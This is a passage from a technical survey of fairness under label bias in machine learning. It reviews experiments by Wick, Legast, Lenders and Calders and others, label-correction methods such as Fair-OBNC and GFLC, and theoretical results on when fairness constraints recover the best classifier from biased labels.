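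To test the argument, Wick and colleagues needed data with both correct and biased labels. They generated one dataset from scratch, making the correct labels independent of the sensitive attribute so that both groups had the same base rate. They made another from COMPAS by treating its records of reoffending as correct and adding label bias. Because the recorded base rates in COMPAS differ between groups, they also made a version with equal rates by leaving some people out.

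They trained an ordinary classifier and three fair ones on the biased labels, and compared them with a classifier trained on the correct labels and with random guesses. One of the fair classifiers was their own, which adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. This penalty needs no labels, so they could calculate it from additional unlabelled data. They measured fairness by the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates, and accuracy by the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. They ran each experiment ten times.

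When Wick and colleagues tested the classifiers on the biased labels, the fairer ones sometimes had lower F1 scores, as earlier studies had found. On the correct labels, with equal base rates, the fair classifiers did better than the ordinary one, and their lead grew as the label bias increased.

The result may seem circular, because restoring equality should help if the correct labels have equal base rates and the bias makes them unequal. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their argument "even appears to beg the question" at this level of generality, but reply that equality alone does not guarantee accuracy, since random guesses are also equal across groups. The experiments therefore show that common ways of enforcing fairness can recover some of the correct decisions, which the assumption of equal base rates does not guarantee. But they still rely on that assumption to make equal acceptance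 rates the right target.

On NeurIPS's review page for *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), a reviewer raised a different objection, that the paper might be attacking a straw man because many researchers already understood that the trade-off concerned accuracy on biased data. The reviewer also pointed out that Fish and colleagues had already used simulated label bias to evaluate fair models. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer conceded that they might have underestimated the confusion in the field. According to the meta-review, the reviewers agreed to accept the paper for its ideas but remained dissatisfied with its execution.

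Later work supports this idea. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) gives a causal explanation of the trade-off and proposes changing the data to approximate a fairer world before training. It also cites other work in which fairness constraints improved accuracy on unbiased data.

### Testing the same models on fair and biased labels

Wick and colleagues used synthetic data and COMPAS, whose original labels are hard to trust. In March 2026, Legast and colleagues made a broader comparison with the student records described earlier. They treated the original labels as fair and the labels after the penalty on boys' or men's scores as biased.

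Legast and colleagues created ten levels of label bias and report results for intensities from 0 to 0.9. At 0.9, before any random noise, only boys with a grade of at least 19 out of 20 would still pass. They regard the highest levels as less realistic. They also created datasets with three kinds of selection bias to compare its effects with those of label bias.

For label bias, they divided each dataset into ten parts and set aside one for testing and one for adjusting the methods that alter a finished model's predictions. They trained neural networks, decision trees and random forests (collections of decision trees that vote on each prediction), with and without eight methods for reducing bias. They used the same division at every bias level, so they could test each model on the same people with either fair or biased labels. The main results are averages for random forests, which were the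 most accurate and stable.

On the Open University science course, the two methods that performed best on the fair labels scored poorly on the biased ones, in both accuracy and equalized odds. Three other methods looked good on the biased labels but were much less accurate on the fair ones. An analyst with only the biased labels would therefore have chosen worse methods over the best two.

Men are a large majority on that course, so the penalty affected most of the test data. On the social science course, where they are a small minority, errors in their labels affect overall accuracy much less. Separate results for each group are more informative in that case.

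A poor score on biased labels does not show that a model is fair, because a model that makes random mistakes would also score poorly. Legast and colleagues conclude that the relationships they found are not enough to work out a model's performance on fair labels from its performance on biased ones.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, by contrast, found that the relative performance of their correction methods was similar on the observed and original test labels. The two studies' results may differ because they used different measures and types of noise. Within a group, random flips at fixed rates pull every model's AUC towards 50% by the same proportion, so they do not change which model ranks people best. Legast and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends on the cut-off, and their penalty mislabelled people with particular scores instead of a random sample. The two studies also compared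 mostly different methods, so the cause remains uncertain.

Several of the methods Legast and colleagues tested improved both accuracy and fairness when measured against the fair labels. Demographic parity and equalized odds also improved together. Legast and colleagues argue that choosing the best trade-off on biased labels can harm both accuracy and fairness, because a model with high accuracy on those labels stays close to the biased data.

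### Real data with two sets of labels

Another way to obtain both fair and biased labels is to ask people to make the biased judgements. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, started with an existing dataset of students' free time, study habits and exam grades. Legast and colleagues took their Portuguese school records from the same dataset. Lenders and Calders assumed that passing or failing the exam was a fair label because every student had a chance to show their ability, whereas a rejected job applicant has no chance to show that they would have done the job well.

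Participants predicted the students' grades from limited information about each student. The hypothesis was that stereotypes of boys as lazier and less mature at school would bias these predictions against boys. A preliminary study found this bias, and a larger experiment produced a biased label for every student. Researchers can therefore train a model on the participants' predictions and test it on the exam results.

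People made the errors in these labels, so the pattern of errors does not depend on a formula the experimenter chose. But participants with limited information would also make ordinary mistakes about both girls and boys, so the difference between the two sets of labels includes inaccuracy as well as discrimination.

The full study, *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), found that methods that do well in the usual evaluation do not necessarily do well on the unbiased labels. In a later thesis, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (2024), Lenders argues that a single mathematical definition of fairness is not enough to evaluate these methods, and that the dataset allows a more precise test.

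*ABCFair* used the same data, which cover 856 students, to compare several fairness methods at different strengths. The models learned from the participants' judgements, and results were averaged over five random splits of the data. Fairer models were less accurate on test labels from the same participants, but on the exam results they were more accurate, which *ABCFair* calls a "synergy". Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels performed worse on the exam results.

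Compared with a simulation, this is stronger evidence that the reversal can happen with human errors, but it comes from one small education dataset. *ABCFair* acknowledges that datasets with two sets of labels are rare and often small, and that some bias probably remains in the exam results.

Even a small number of cases with both biased and unbiased labels can be useful. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) use such a subset to estimate how often labels change in each group and direction. They build these rates into the training of a classifier, so that it learns to predict the unbiased label even though most of its training data are biased. In their experiments, this improved both fairness and accuracy on unbiased labels. They do not learn the rates and the classifier together from the biased data, because more than one combination could fit the data equally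 well.

### When the trade-off is real

The finding that there is no trade-off depends on what the correct labels look like. The "fair world framework" of Favier and colleagues assumes that a fairness criterion holds in an underlying fair world and that a biased process has distorted the records. Under those assumptions, a model that predicted the fair world perfectly would also satisfy the criterion.

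They contrast this with the older "legal constraint framework", which requires a model to be fair and, within that limit, as accurate as possible. If the data are correct but do not satisfy the fairness requirement, meeting it reduces accuracy. The requirement may still be justified, but not on the grounds that it improves accuracy.

The answer depends on the true base rates. In the hiring example, suppose instead that 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified, and a model ranks the applicants perfectly. To satisfy demographic parity, it accepts the top 50 of each, including 10 unqualified women. Without the constraint, it copies recruiters who recognise all the qualified men but turn down some qualified women. If the recruiters turn down 5 qualified women, the constraint replaces 5 mistakes with 10 and reduces accuracy on the correct labels. If they turn down 20, it replaces 20 mistakes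 with 10 and improves accuracy.

Wick and colleagues found this pattern on the version of COMPAS with unequal base rates. When there was little label bias, enforcing fairness reduced accuracy even on the labels they treated as correct. Once the bias was large enough, enforcing fairness improved accuracy. They say that their conclusions do not apply where their assumptions fail, and that earlier work on the trade-off is sound under its own assumptions.

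Analysts of real data rarely know how many qualified people the records have missed, so they usually cannot tell whether demographic parity would raise or lower accuracy. The result from Legast and colleagues is good evidence about what happens when the true base rates are nearly equal, but it does not show whether those rates are nearly equal in hiring or criminal justice.

*ABCFair* also reports a trade-off between accuracy and fairness on census data that it describes as free of label bias, although other biases remain. An ordinary model correctly predicted whether people had public health insurance 78.8% of the time, but at least one group's rate of positive predictions differed from the overall rate by about 50%. The groups were defined by sex, age or race, one attribute at a time. The most accurate method that kept this difference to 10% or less was right 77.5% of the time. The loss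 of accuracy was small, but it could not be attributed to testing against wrong labels.

A trade-off between fairness and accuracy can arise even when the labels are correct and the base rates are equal, because real models make mistakes. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, explains that the most accurate model may make more errors in one group than in another. If nobody can improve its predictions for the worse-off group, the only way to equalise the errors is to worsen its predictions for the other group. Researchers have sometimes avoided this by collecting more data or accounting for bias in their existing data, which improved both fairness and accuracy.

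## Correcting the injected errors

A company that suspects its labels are biased can try to repair them before it trains a model. In label correction, an algorithm estimates which labels are wrong by finding those that do not fit the rest of the data, such as the rejection of an applicant who closely resembles people the company hired. It changes those labels, and an ordinary learning algorithm then trains on the repaired data. Most correction methods were designed to fix careless mistakes rather than discrimination.

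### Six correction methods

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared six existing methods in 2023, none of which has a fairness goal.

Polishing, the simplest correction method, trains several models on different samples of the data and gives each person the label that most of the models predict.

Ordering-based correction also trains a set of classifiers and lets them vote, but changes only the labels with the most votes against them. If v classifiers vote and vy of them vote for the recorded label, the margin is (2vy − v)/v. Nine votes out of ten against a label give a margin of −0.8, and six out of ten give −0.2. The method ranks the labels with negative margins, starting with the most negative, and changes as many as the user has specified.

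Bayesian entropy correction uses several Bayesian classifiers to estimate each person's probability of belonging to each class. It then calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the classes are equally likely. If the entropy is low and the predicted class differs from the label, the method changes the label. It repeats these steps until it meets a stopping rule.

Self-training correction first uses a filter to separate suspicious labels from apparently clean ones. It then trains a model on the clean part, relabels the suspicious case most likely to be mislabeled, and moves it to the clean part. It repeats these last steps until it has corrected a chosen proportion of the labels.

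Clustering-based correction groups similar people several times, with a different number of clusters each time. Each cluster gives its members a weight for each class. These weights depend on the cluster's size and favour its most common label. The method adds up each person's weights for each class and assigns the class with the highest total.

Hybrid correction combines clustering with classifiers. It treats a person's label as reliable if that label matches the label of their cluster, and trains two very different models on the reliable cases. When both models predict the same class for one of the remaining cases, the method assigns that class and adds the case to the reliable ones. It then repeats the process.

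### Repaired labels and fairer models

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues injected positive or balanced bias into their nine OpenML datasets at a range of noise rates, and applied each method to the training labels. They trained logistic regression on the original, corrupted and corrected labels. They also calculated a reconstruction score for each method:

r = number of people whose corrected label equals their original label / number of people

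A high score is easy to get when few labels are wrong to begin with. Positive bias at τ = 0.2 corrupts only about 3% of the labels in the chemical data, so a method that changed nothing would score about 0.97.

Ordering-based correction had the highest reconstruction score under both types of bias, but its models performed much like those trained on the corrupted labels. Polishing and self-training improved results slightly, mainly in fairness. Clustering-based correction kept the gap in false positive rates smallest, even at high noise rates, but its models had a noticeably lower AUC. Bayesian entropy correction had a low AUC and a small gap, which suggests that it also trades accuracy for fairness. The hybrid method best balanced accuracy and fairness, and it improved both on the original test labels.

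The paper presents these results as graphs, so readers can rank the methods more reliably than they can estimate the differences between them. All the models used a cut-off of 0.5, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues consider unrealistic for many decisions where discrimination matters.

An invented example shows why a better reconstruction score doesn't always mean fairer labels. Among the earlier 1,000 people, each group of 500 has 200 true positives, but biased decisions have turned 40 of the disadvantaged group's positives into negatives. A cautious method corrects 10 of these errors and changes nothing else. A careless method makes many mistakes but spreads them evenly, so each group ends up with 20 positives labelled negative and 20 negatives labelled positive.

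| | No correction | Cautious method | Careless method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, disadvantaged group | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong labels, advantaged group | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Reconstruction score | 96% | 97% | 92% |
| Recorded base rates (disadvantaged, advantaged) | 32%, 40% | 34%, 40% | 40%, 40% |
| True chance needed for acceptance (disadvantaged, advantaged) | 0.63, 0.50 | 0.59, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.52 |

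The last row assumes that the remaining errors are random within each group and class, and that the model can distinguish the groups. The cautious method leaves only 3% of the labels wrong, but all of these errors are in the disadvantaged group, whose members still face a higher standard. The careless method leaves more than twice as many errors but results in the same standard for everyone.

The effect of a correction method also depends on which errors it repairs. Under positive bias with τ = 0.2, a member of the protected group with a true chance of 0.05 has an observed chance of 0.24. Most classifiers will vote against a positive label for such a person, and about four in five of the positive labels such people receive are wrong. Someone with a true chance of 0.4, however, has an observed chance of 0.52. The classifiers vote for a positive label, so ordering-based correction keeps that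 label even when it is wrong. Errors of this second kind, not the first, lower the group's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.375. A method can therefore repair many obvious errors and barely change the model's decisions, which may be what happened in the experiments.

### Detectors that learn the bias

A corrector learns from the same biased labels it is meant to repair, so polishing could even make the bias worse. If it learned the observed chances exactly in the example above, it would give a positive label to everyone in the protected group with a true chance above 0.375. In a group whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is 62.5% of people, compared with 60% under the injected noise and 50% originally. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found small improvements, which shows that results on real data can be better than in this example.

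One response is to look for errors in each group separately. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) does this, removing people whose labels look wrong instead of changing the labels. The method adapts confident learning, which *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) describes as estimating the label errors, pruning them and training again. Li and colleagues train a separate classifier for each group and calculate the average predicted probability of a positive label among the group's members who have one. They then remove any member with a negative label whose predicted probability is at least that high. A matching rule removes people with doubtful positive labels.

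The separate thresholds can offset the bias. Suppose that true chances of a positive outcome are evenly spread in two equally large groups, and that a fifth of one group's positives are recorded as negatives. The thresholds, which are the average observed chances among recorded positives, would be 0.67 in the unaffected group and 0.53 in the other. Both correspond to a true chance of 0.67. A single threshold for everyone would be about 0.61, and it would flag negative labels in the affected group only above a true chance of 0.76, compared with 0.61 in the unaffected group. Because outcomes are unpredictable, separate thresholds would still flag many correct labels, including half of the negative labels they flagged in the affected group and all of those in the unaffected group.

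Li and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 synthetic people, 30% of them in the disadvantaged group. They set ε+ to 0.4 and ε− to 0.05 for that group, and ε+ to 0.05 and ε− to 0.2 for the majority. Separate detectors for the two groups found more of the wrong labels than a shared one, and a larger share of the labels they removed were wrong. The advantage was greatest for the disadvantaged group. The data suited separate detectors, because Li and colleagues made the features predict the outcome so differently in the two groups that the best dividing lines were almost at right angles.

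### Adding a fairness goal

In 2024, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues modified ordering-based correction so that it also evens out the groups' recorded base rates. Their method, Fair-OBNC, works as follows:

1. Train a set of classifiers on the corrupted labels, if desired without the sensitive attribute and its proxies, and rank the labels they disagree with.
2. Calculate the share of positives in the whole dataset, P, and choose a tolerance D. Each group's base rate should lie between P(1 − D) and P(1 + D).
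3. Go down the ranking and change a label only if this moves the person's group towards that range.
4. Stop when every group is within the range, when the number of changes reaches a set limit, or when the remaining disagreements are too weak.

The experiment used a bank fraud dataset whose records, according to *Turning the Tables*, were generated by a program from anonymised real ones. The positive class is fraud, so a false positive label harms an honest applicant. The applicants were split into two groups of about equal size, those aged 50 or over and those younger. Before adding noise, the researchers shuffled the age column, which removed any connection between age and the other features or the labels. They then corrupted only the older group's labels, at rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, in negatives, positives or both.

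The table shows the labels after correction, when noise had flipped 20% of the older group's negatives to positives. The figures are averages over 50 random settings of each method. The "no correction" column follows from the noise rate and a fraud rate of 1.15%. Massaging, the older repair method mentioned earlier, changes labels in both groups until their base rates match.

| | No correction | Ordering-based | Fair-OBNC | Massaging |
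|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score | 90.1% | 81.3% | 92.4% | 89.9% |
| Honest older applicants labelled as fraudsters | 20.0% | 16.9% | 11.3% | 10.2% |
| Honest younger applicants labelled as fraudsters | 0% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Older fraudsters labelled as honest | 0% | 91.6% | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| Younger fraudsters labelled as honest | 0% | 90.3% | 0% | 0% |

Fair-OBNC had the best reconstruction score of the three methods at 10% and 20% noise on negatives, but leaving the labels unchanged would have scored almost as well. At 5% noise it scored 97.9%, against about 97.5% for the unchanged labels. It removed over two-fifths of the false fraud labels on older applicants, but added new ones to younger applicants and relabeled nearly a quarter of the older fraudsters as legitimate. Massaging hardly changed the number of errors. It made the groups equal mostly by moving half of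 the false fraud labels from older applicants to younger ones.

Ordering-based correction, the best at reconstruction in the 2023 comparison, was by far the worst here. It changed 27% of all labels on average, although at most 10% were wrong. Its score rose with the noise rate because the number of real errors came closer to the number of changes. Its poor result therefore reflects a bad choice of how many labels to change more than the quality of the ranking, but a user with real data would not know the right number either.

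When the noise affected only positives, Fair-OBNC corrected almost none of the errors but scored at least 99.8%, because fraud is so rare that these errors barely affect the score. At a noise rate of 20%, 19.4% of older fraudsters were still labelled honest after correction.

The researchers then trained LightGBM models, which combine many decision trees, and flagged the 1% of applicants with the highest scores. They measured demographic parity by dividing the lower group's rate of positive predictions by the higher group's, so 1 means equal rates. Fair-OBNC raised this ratio by 150% on average compared with training on the corrupted labels, but the models detected slightly less fraud. Resampling the data to equalise the recorded fraud rates, without changing any label, worked about as well except at 10% noise, where Fair-OBNC did clearly better. The researchers ran no significance tests.

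Massaging made the recorded fraud rates almost equal, but models trained on the massaged data had a parity ratio of zero. Massaging relabels the younger applicants who look most like fraudsters, so their features fit their new labels and a model gives them very high scores. The random errors among older applicants fit no pattern. As a result, all the applicants in the top 1% of scores came from the younger group, whose labels had been clean before massaging.

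Shuffling the ages also made the task unusually easy. Since no other feature reveals age, a developer could have removed the disparity by training the final model without the age column. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the sensitive attribute would not work if other features revealed it, as they do in many real datasets.

### Correction with a graph of similar cases

*GFLC* (2025) presents a method of the same name that compares each person's label with those of similar people. It connects every applicant to the 10 others with the most similar features, giving closer neighbours more weight. It then uses a measure called Forman–Ricci curvature to adjust these weights twice, strengthening connections that are strong relative to those around them and weakening the rest. This is meant to reduce the influence of stray connections between dissimilar groups of applicants.

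Each label then receives a score for how urgently it needs correction:

score = 0.2 × (1 − M) + 0.6 × L + 0.2 × ΔDP

M measures how confident a classifier is about the person. L adds up the weights of neighbours whose labels differ from the person's, so it is highest for an apparent fraudster surrounded by very similar honest applicants. ΔDP is the change in the parity ratio if the label were flipped. GFLC prioritises cases about which the classifier is unsure, whereas ordering-based correction starts with those where the classifier is most confident that the label is wrong. ΔDP is the same for everyone with the same group and label, so it can steer corrections towards a group but cannot identify which members have wrong labels.

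The experiments used the same fraud data, with ages shuffled and label noise added only to the older group. The noise flipped labels in both classes at equal rates of 5%, 10% or 20%.

| Noise rate | AUC, GFLC | AUC, Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.783 |
| 20% | 0.799 | 0.752 |

GFLC's parity ratio stayed close to 1 at every cut-off from 0 to 0.6. With 5% noise, Fair-OBNC's ratio fell from 1 to about 0.05 as the cut-off rose, and its gap in true positive rates reached 18 percentage points, while GFLC's stayed at about 5. GFLC's advantage in detecting fraud was less consistent, and Fair-OBNC detected slightly more at 20% noise and cut-offs above 0.15.

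The comparison favours GFLC because it sets one fixed configuration of GFLC against the average of 50 random configurations of Fair-OBNC, including bad ones. It also leaves out a model trained on the uncorrected labels, so it cannot show how much either method helped.

GFLC takes the number of labels to change from Fair-OBNC's rule, with a tolerance of 5%. At 20% noise, the recorded fraud rate is 20.7% among older applicants and 1.15% among younger ones, which averages 10.9%. The rule's target for both groups is that average, although the true rate in each is 1.15%. It therefore requires clearing 9.2% of the older applicants and relabelling an equal number of younger applicants as fraudsters. Even if every older applicant cleared were honest, nearly all of the new fraud labels would be wrong, so the total number of errors would stay about the same. *GFLC* reports no reconstruction score that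 could reveal this.

### Whether equal noise counts as discrimination

Flipping both classes at the same rate still biases the older group's labels towards fraud, because fraud is so rare in these data that almost all the errors are false accusations. The noise raises the group's recorded fraud rate from 1.15% to 6.0%, 10.9% and 20.7% at the three noise rates.

Sulaiman (2026), in *From Data to Fair Decisions*, a doctoral thesis that includes GFLC, calls the noise "intentionally biased". That description fits its effect on the recorded rates, but its effect on decisions depends on the cut-off. With both flip rates at 0.2, even an older applicant who is certain to be honest has a 0.2 chance of being recorded as fraudulent. A model that learned these chances exactly would flag every older applicant at any cut-off below 0.2. At a cut-off of 0.5, it would treat older and younger applicants alike.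 The experiment therefore simulates strong discrimination at the low cut-offs a bank would probably use for a rare crime, and little or none near 0.5.

### When the goal matches the bias

Both fairness-aware methods assume that the groups have equal fraud rates, which is true in this experiment but might not be for a real user. Shuffling the ages makes the true fraud rates equal, the noise makes the recorded rates unequal, and the methods are designed to make them equal again. The researchers then judge success mainly by whether the models flag both groups equally often. Sulaiman uses demographic parity both to diagnose the injected bias and to guide its correction. A method built around equal rates may do well in such a test because the true rates are equal, even if it cannot detect wrong labels.

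*GFLC* also reports smaller gaps in true and false positive rates, but these add little independent support, because any model that ignores age will satisfy all the fairness measures in the shuffled data, apart from chance differences. The higher AUC reported in *GFLC* is better evidence, though the uneven choice of settings weakens it.

A harder test would start with correct labels and unequal base rates. Suppose 2% of older applicants and 1% of younger ones commit fraud. With a tolerance of 5%, GFLC's rule would still require relabeling about a fifth of the older fraudsters as honest and a similar number of honest younger applicants as fraudsters. Bias can also leave the recorded rates equal, as in the earlier example of teachers who misjudge as many deserving girls as undeserving ones. A method that only equalizes rates would leave those errors in place.

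The hybrid method's success in the 2023 comparison is less open to this objection. It had no fairness goal, and in most of the nine datasets the groups' base rates differed before any noise was added, so it could not succeed simply by making the rates equal.

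## How the type of noise decides which remedy works

A developer who suspects label bias can also leave the labels alone and change how the model learns from them. One option is to add a fairness constraint, such as equal opportunity, so that the learning algorithm looks for the rule with the fewest errors among those that satisfy the constraint. The algorithm has only the observed labels, so it uses them both to count errors and to check the constraint. As a result, a constraint that completely undoes one kind of label noise can do serious damage under another.

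### Recovering the best classifier from flipped positives

Blum and Stangl proved that training under equal opportunity can recover the most accurate possible classifier from badly biased labels. For one-sided flipping, they make these assumptions:

- Each group has its own best classifier, and both classifiers accept the same share p of their group.
- Both classifiers are wrong about the same share η of people, at random. Anyone the best classifier accepts therefore has a true chance of 1 − η of being positive, and anyone it rejects has a true chance of η.
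- The bias flips only the disadvantaged group's positives, at the rate ε+.
- The algorithm knows or can infer each person's group, and it has unlimited data.

The first two assumptions imply equal base rates. Blum and Stangl concede that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to offences that groups commit at similar rates yet are arrested for at very different rates.

Suppose there are 3,000 people, a third of them in the disadvantaged group (r = 1/3). Let p = 0.5, η = 0.2 and ε+ = 0.5. In the table, "should accept" refers to the people the best classifier accepts.

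| | People | Truly positive | Recorded positive | Recorded negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, should accept | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| Advantaged, should reject | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Disadvantaged, should accept | 500 | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Disadvantaged, should reject | 500 | 100 | 50 | 450 |

Only 40% of the disadvantaged people who should be accepted have a positive label in the training data. Measured against these labels, accepting them produces 300 errors and rejecting them produces 200, so ordinary training rejects the whole group. Measured against the correct labels, the resulting classifier makes 900 errors, compared with 600 for the best classifier.

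Equal opportunity rules this out, because the recorded true positive rate would be 80% in the advantaged group and zero in the disadvantaged group. The best classifier satisfies equal opportunity because it accepts 800 of the 1,000 recorded positives in the advantaged group and 200 of the 250 in the disadvantaged group, or 80% of each.

Under the constraint, rejecting disadvantaged people who should be accepted also increases the total number of recorded errors. Rejecting five of them removes one recorded error on average, but to keep the true positive rates equal, the algorithm would also have to reject ten advantaged people who should be accepted, which adds six. Rejecting everyone in both groups would produce 1,250 recorded errors, while the best classifier produces 750.

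When flips are the only bias, the recovery condition simplifies to

2rε+(1 − η) < 1 − 2η

In the example, the left side of the condition is about 0.27 and the right side is 0.6. If the disadvantaged group makes up no more than a third of the data and η is below 0.25, the condition holds for every flip rate below 1. This result assumes unlimited data, and at ε+ = 0.95 the example would contain only 25 recorded positives from the disadvantaged group. If the groups were the same size, recovery would fail once ε+ exceeded 0.75. The algorithm would then satisfy the constraint by rejecting everyone in both groups.

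Recovery works because, as before, randomly flipping positives leaves the measured true positive rate (TPR) unchanged. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a general formula for the measured rate in a group:

measured TPR = P(Y = 1 | Ỹ = 1) × TPR + P(Y = 0 | Ỹ = 1) × FPR

FPR is the false positive rate on the correct labels. If the bias only turns positives into negatives, the first probability is 1 and the second is 0.

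### Equalized odds and demographic parity

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and the flips do change those. In the example, the best classifier accepts 300 of the disadvantaged group's 750 recorded negatives, or 40%, compared with 20% in the advantaged group. Most of those 300 people are mislabelled positives, but all of them count as false positives, so the constraint excludes the best classifier.

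Among the rules that satisfy equalized odds, the one with the fewest recorded errors makes the right decisions for the disadvantaged group and worse ones for the advantaged group. It rejects about 7% of the advantaged people it should accept and accepts about 27% of those it should reject. The advantaged group's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, although all its labels are correct. The rule makes 800 mistakes in total, still fewer than the 900 from ordinary training.

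Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity fails too, but their worked example involves people missing from the data. Half of each group is positive, the best classifier makes no mistakes, and the bias removes half of the disadvantaged group's positives. Only a third of the people left in that group are positive, so the best classifier accepts a third of them and half of the other group. To make these rates equal, as demographic parity requires, the algorithm would have to make wrong decisions.

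They report similar limitations for label bias, but flipping a label does not remove anyone. Among the 3,000 people, the best classifier still accepts half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. It also makes the fewest errors on the recorded labels of any rule that satisfies demographic parity, so training under this constraint recovers it. Sharma and Deshpande derived the exact condition for demographic parity, and when flips are the only bias, it simplifies to the same inequality as for equal opportunity. Missing people therefore cause a problem for demographic parity that flipped labels do not.

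Favier and colleagues propose choosing a remedy by asking how the suspected bias affects the measure that the remedy optimises. In Blum and Stangl's model, equal opportunity tolerates the widest range of biases. It can recover the best classifier even if some of the disadvantaged group's positives and negatives are missing at random and some of the remaining positives are mislabelled as negative.

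### How far recovery extends

Blum and Stangl showed that their condition is sufficient. Sharma and Deshpande proved that it is also necessary, and then relaxed the other assumptions.

The same condition still guarantees recovery when some people are harder to predict than others, as long as base rates and acceptance rates are equal across groups and η is set to the highest error rate. For example, if the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time about some people and 20% of the time about the rest, η is 0.2.

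Real data also contain borderline cases, with true chances close to 0.5. Sharma and Deshpande handle these with a classifier that can abstain, for example by passing a case to a person. Under the same condition, training on the biased labels recovers this classifier's decisions in every case where it does not abstain. The result holds for any distribution of true chances, but it gives no guarantee for borderline applicants, whose decisions label bias is most likely to change.

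Their most general result covers restricted types of model, such as logistic regression, which may be unable to represent the best possible rule. It requires the most accurate model of the chosen type to remain the most accurate after small distortions of the true chances. If flips are the only bias, this must hold for distortions of size rε+, or about 0.17 in the example. A developer would find this hard to check without correct labels.

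All of these results hold only if the classifier being recovered satisfies equal opportunity on the correct labels. They do not apply if the most accurate classifier has unequal true positive rates across groups, as the models trained on Adult did before Ceccon and colleagues flipped any labels.

### When negatives are recorded as positives

Now suppose the bias leaves positive labels unchanged and turns half of the disadvantaged group's negative labels into positive ones. The best classifier accepts 450 of that group's 750 recorded positives, or 60%, and 80% of the advantaged group's. It no longer satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels, because many of the disadvantaged group's recorded positives are people it correctly rejects.

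The damage depends on whether the model can treat the groups differently. If the same features identify the people to accept in both groups, a developer might train one rule for everyone. Ordinary training would then find the best classifier, because the advantaged group's correct labels outweigh the errors. But under equal opportunity, a shared rule can have equal measured rates only if it accepts people it should reject at the same rate as people it should accept. The algorithm would therefore accept everyone, raising the advantaged group's error rate from 20% to 50%.

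Separate rules avoid this. Ordinary training would accept the whole disadvantaged group and be wrong about half of it. Equal opportunity would reduce that group's error rate to 35% and leave the advantaged group's decisions unchanged.

Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for flips in both directions at the same rate. They consider two groups that are identical except that one has noisy labels, and a classifier with the same true error rates in both. If the classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the observed labels, its true positive rate must equal its false positive rate, so its predictions are useless. By Sharma and Deshpande's formula, the measured true positive rate in the noisy group is an average of the true and false positive rates. This average can equal the true positive rate only if the two rates are equal.

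Wang and colleagues' first example is less convincing. The first of two yes-or-no features determines the true class. Group A has 100 people, all correctly labeled. Group B has 400, and 70% of its true negatives are labeled positive. The correct rule accepts everyone labeled positive in group A but only 59% of those labeled positive in group B, so it fails equal opportunity. Wang and colleagues present another rule that uses the second feature. It accepts half of the people labeled positive in each group but classifies only half of group A correctly.

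They call this rule the best one that satisfies the constraint, but accepting everyone also satisfies it, with 110 recorded errors instead of 250. A shared rule trained without any constraint would also accept everyone. Group A's accuracy is 50% in all these cases, so the constraint is not what harms the group.

Their experiment on Adult provides better evidence. They flipped 30% of women's labels in both classes and none of men's, then trained one classifier without a constraint and another constrained to have equal true positive rates. The positive class is apparently the lower income.

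| | No constraint | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, women | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| True positive rate, men | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate, women | 53.4% | 78.1% |
| False positive rate, men | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy, women | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy, men | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The constraint lowered men's accuracy by 7 percentage points, although their labels were correct. Women's accuracy fell slightly below the 89% that a classifier would achieve by predicting a low income for every woman. Wang and colleagues do not report results for a model trained under the same constraint on correct labels, so some of this loss may be unrelated to the noise. In a separate test of equalized odds, the same noise lowered overall accuracy only from 83.8% to 81.4%.

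### Correcting the loss for known flip rates

Wang and colleagues propose two ways of building the flip rates into training. The first changes the loss, the penalty for each prediction, so that its average over the observed labels equals the ordinary loss on the correct ones. If L(+) is the ordinary loss when the label is positive and L(−) the loss when it is negative, the corrected losses are

recorded positive: [(1 − ε−)L(+) − ε+L(−)] / (1 − ε+ − ε−)

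recorded negative: [(1 − ε+)L(−) − ε−L(+)] / (1 − ε+ − ε−)

In the example with ε+ = 0.5, the loss is 2 for rejecting a recorded positive, −1 for accepting one, 1 for accepting a recorded negative and 0 for rejecting one. Of the 500 disadvantaged people who should be accepted, 200 are recorded as positive and 300 as negative. Accepting them all therefore gives a total loss of 300 − 200 = 100, while rejecting them all gives 2 × 200 = 400. These totals equal the numbers of mistakes on the correct labels, so the algorithm would not need a fairness constraint to find the best classifier.

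High flip rates make this correction unstable. In the main experiment on Adult, ε+ and ε− for men add up to 0.9, so the formula divides by 0.1 and greatly magnifies chance variation in the labels.

The second method, group peer loss, needs only the sum of each group's flip rates. It takes the loss for a person and subtracts a multiple of the loss from pairing the features of one random group member with the label of another. This removes the reward for predictions that match the labels only by chance. The method then divides the result by 1 − ε+ − ε−, which gives more weight to groups with noisier labels.

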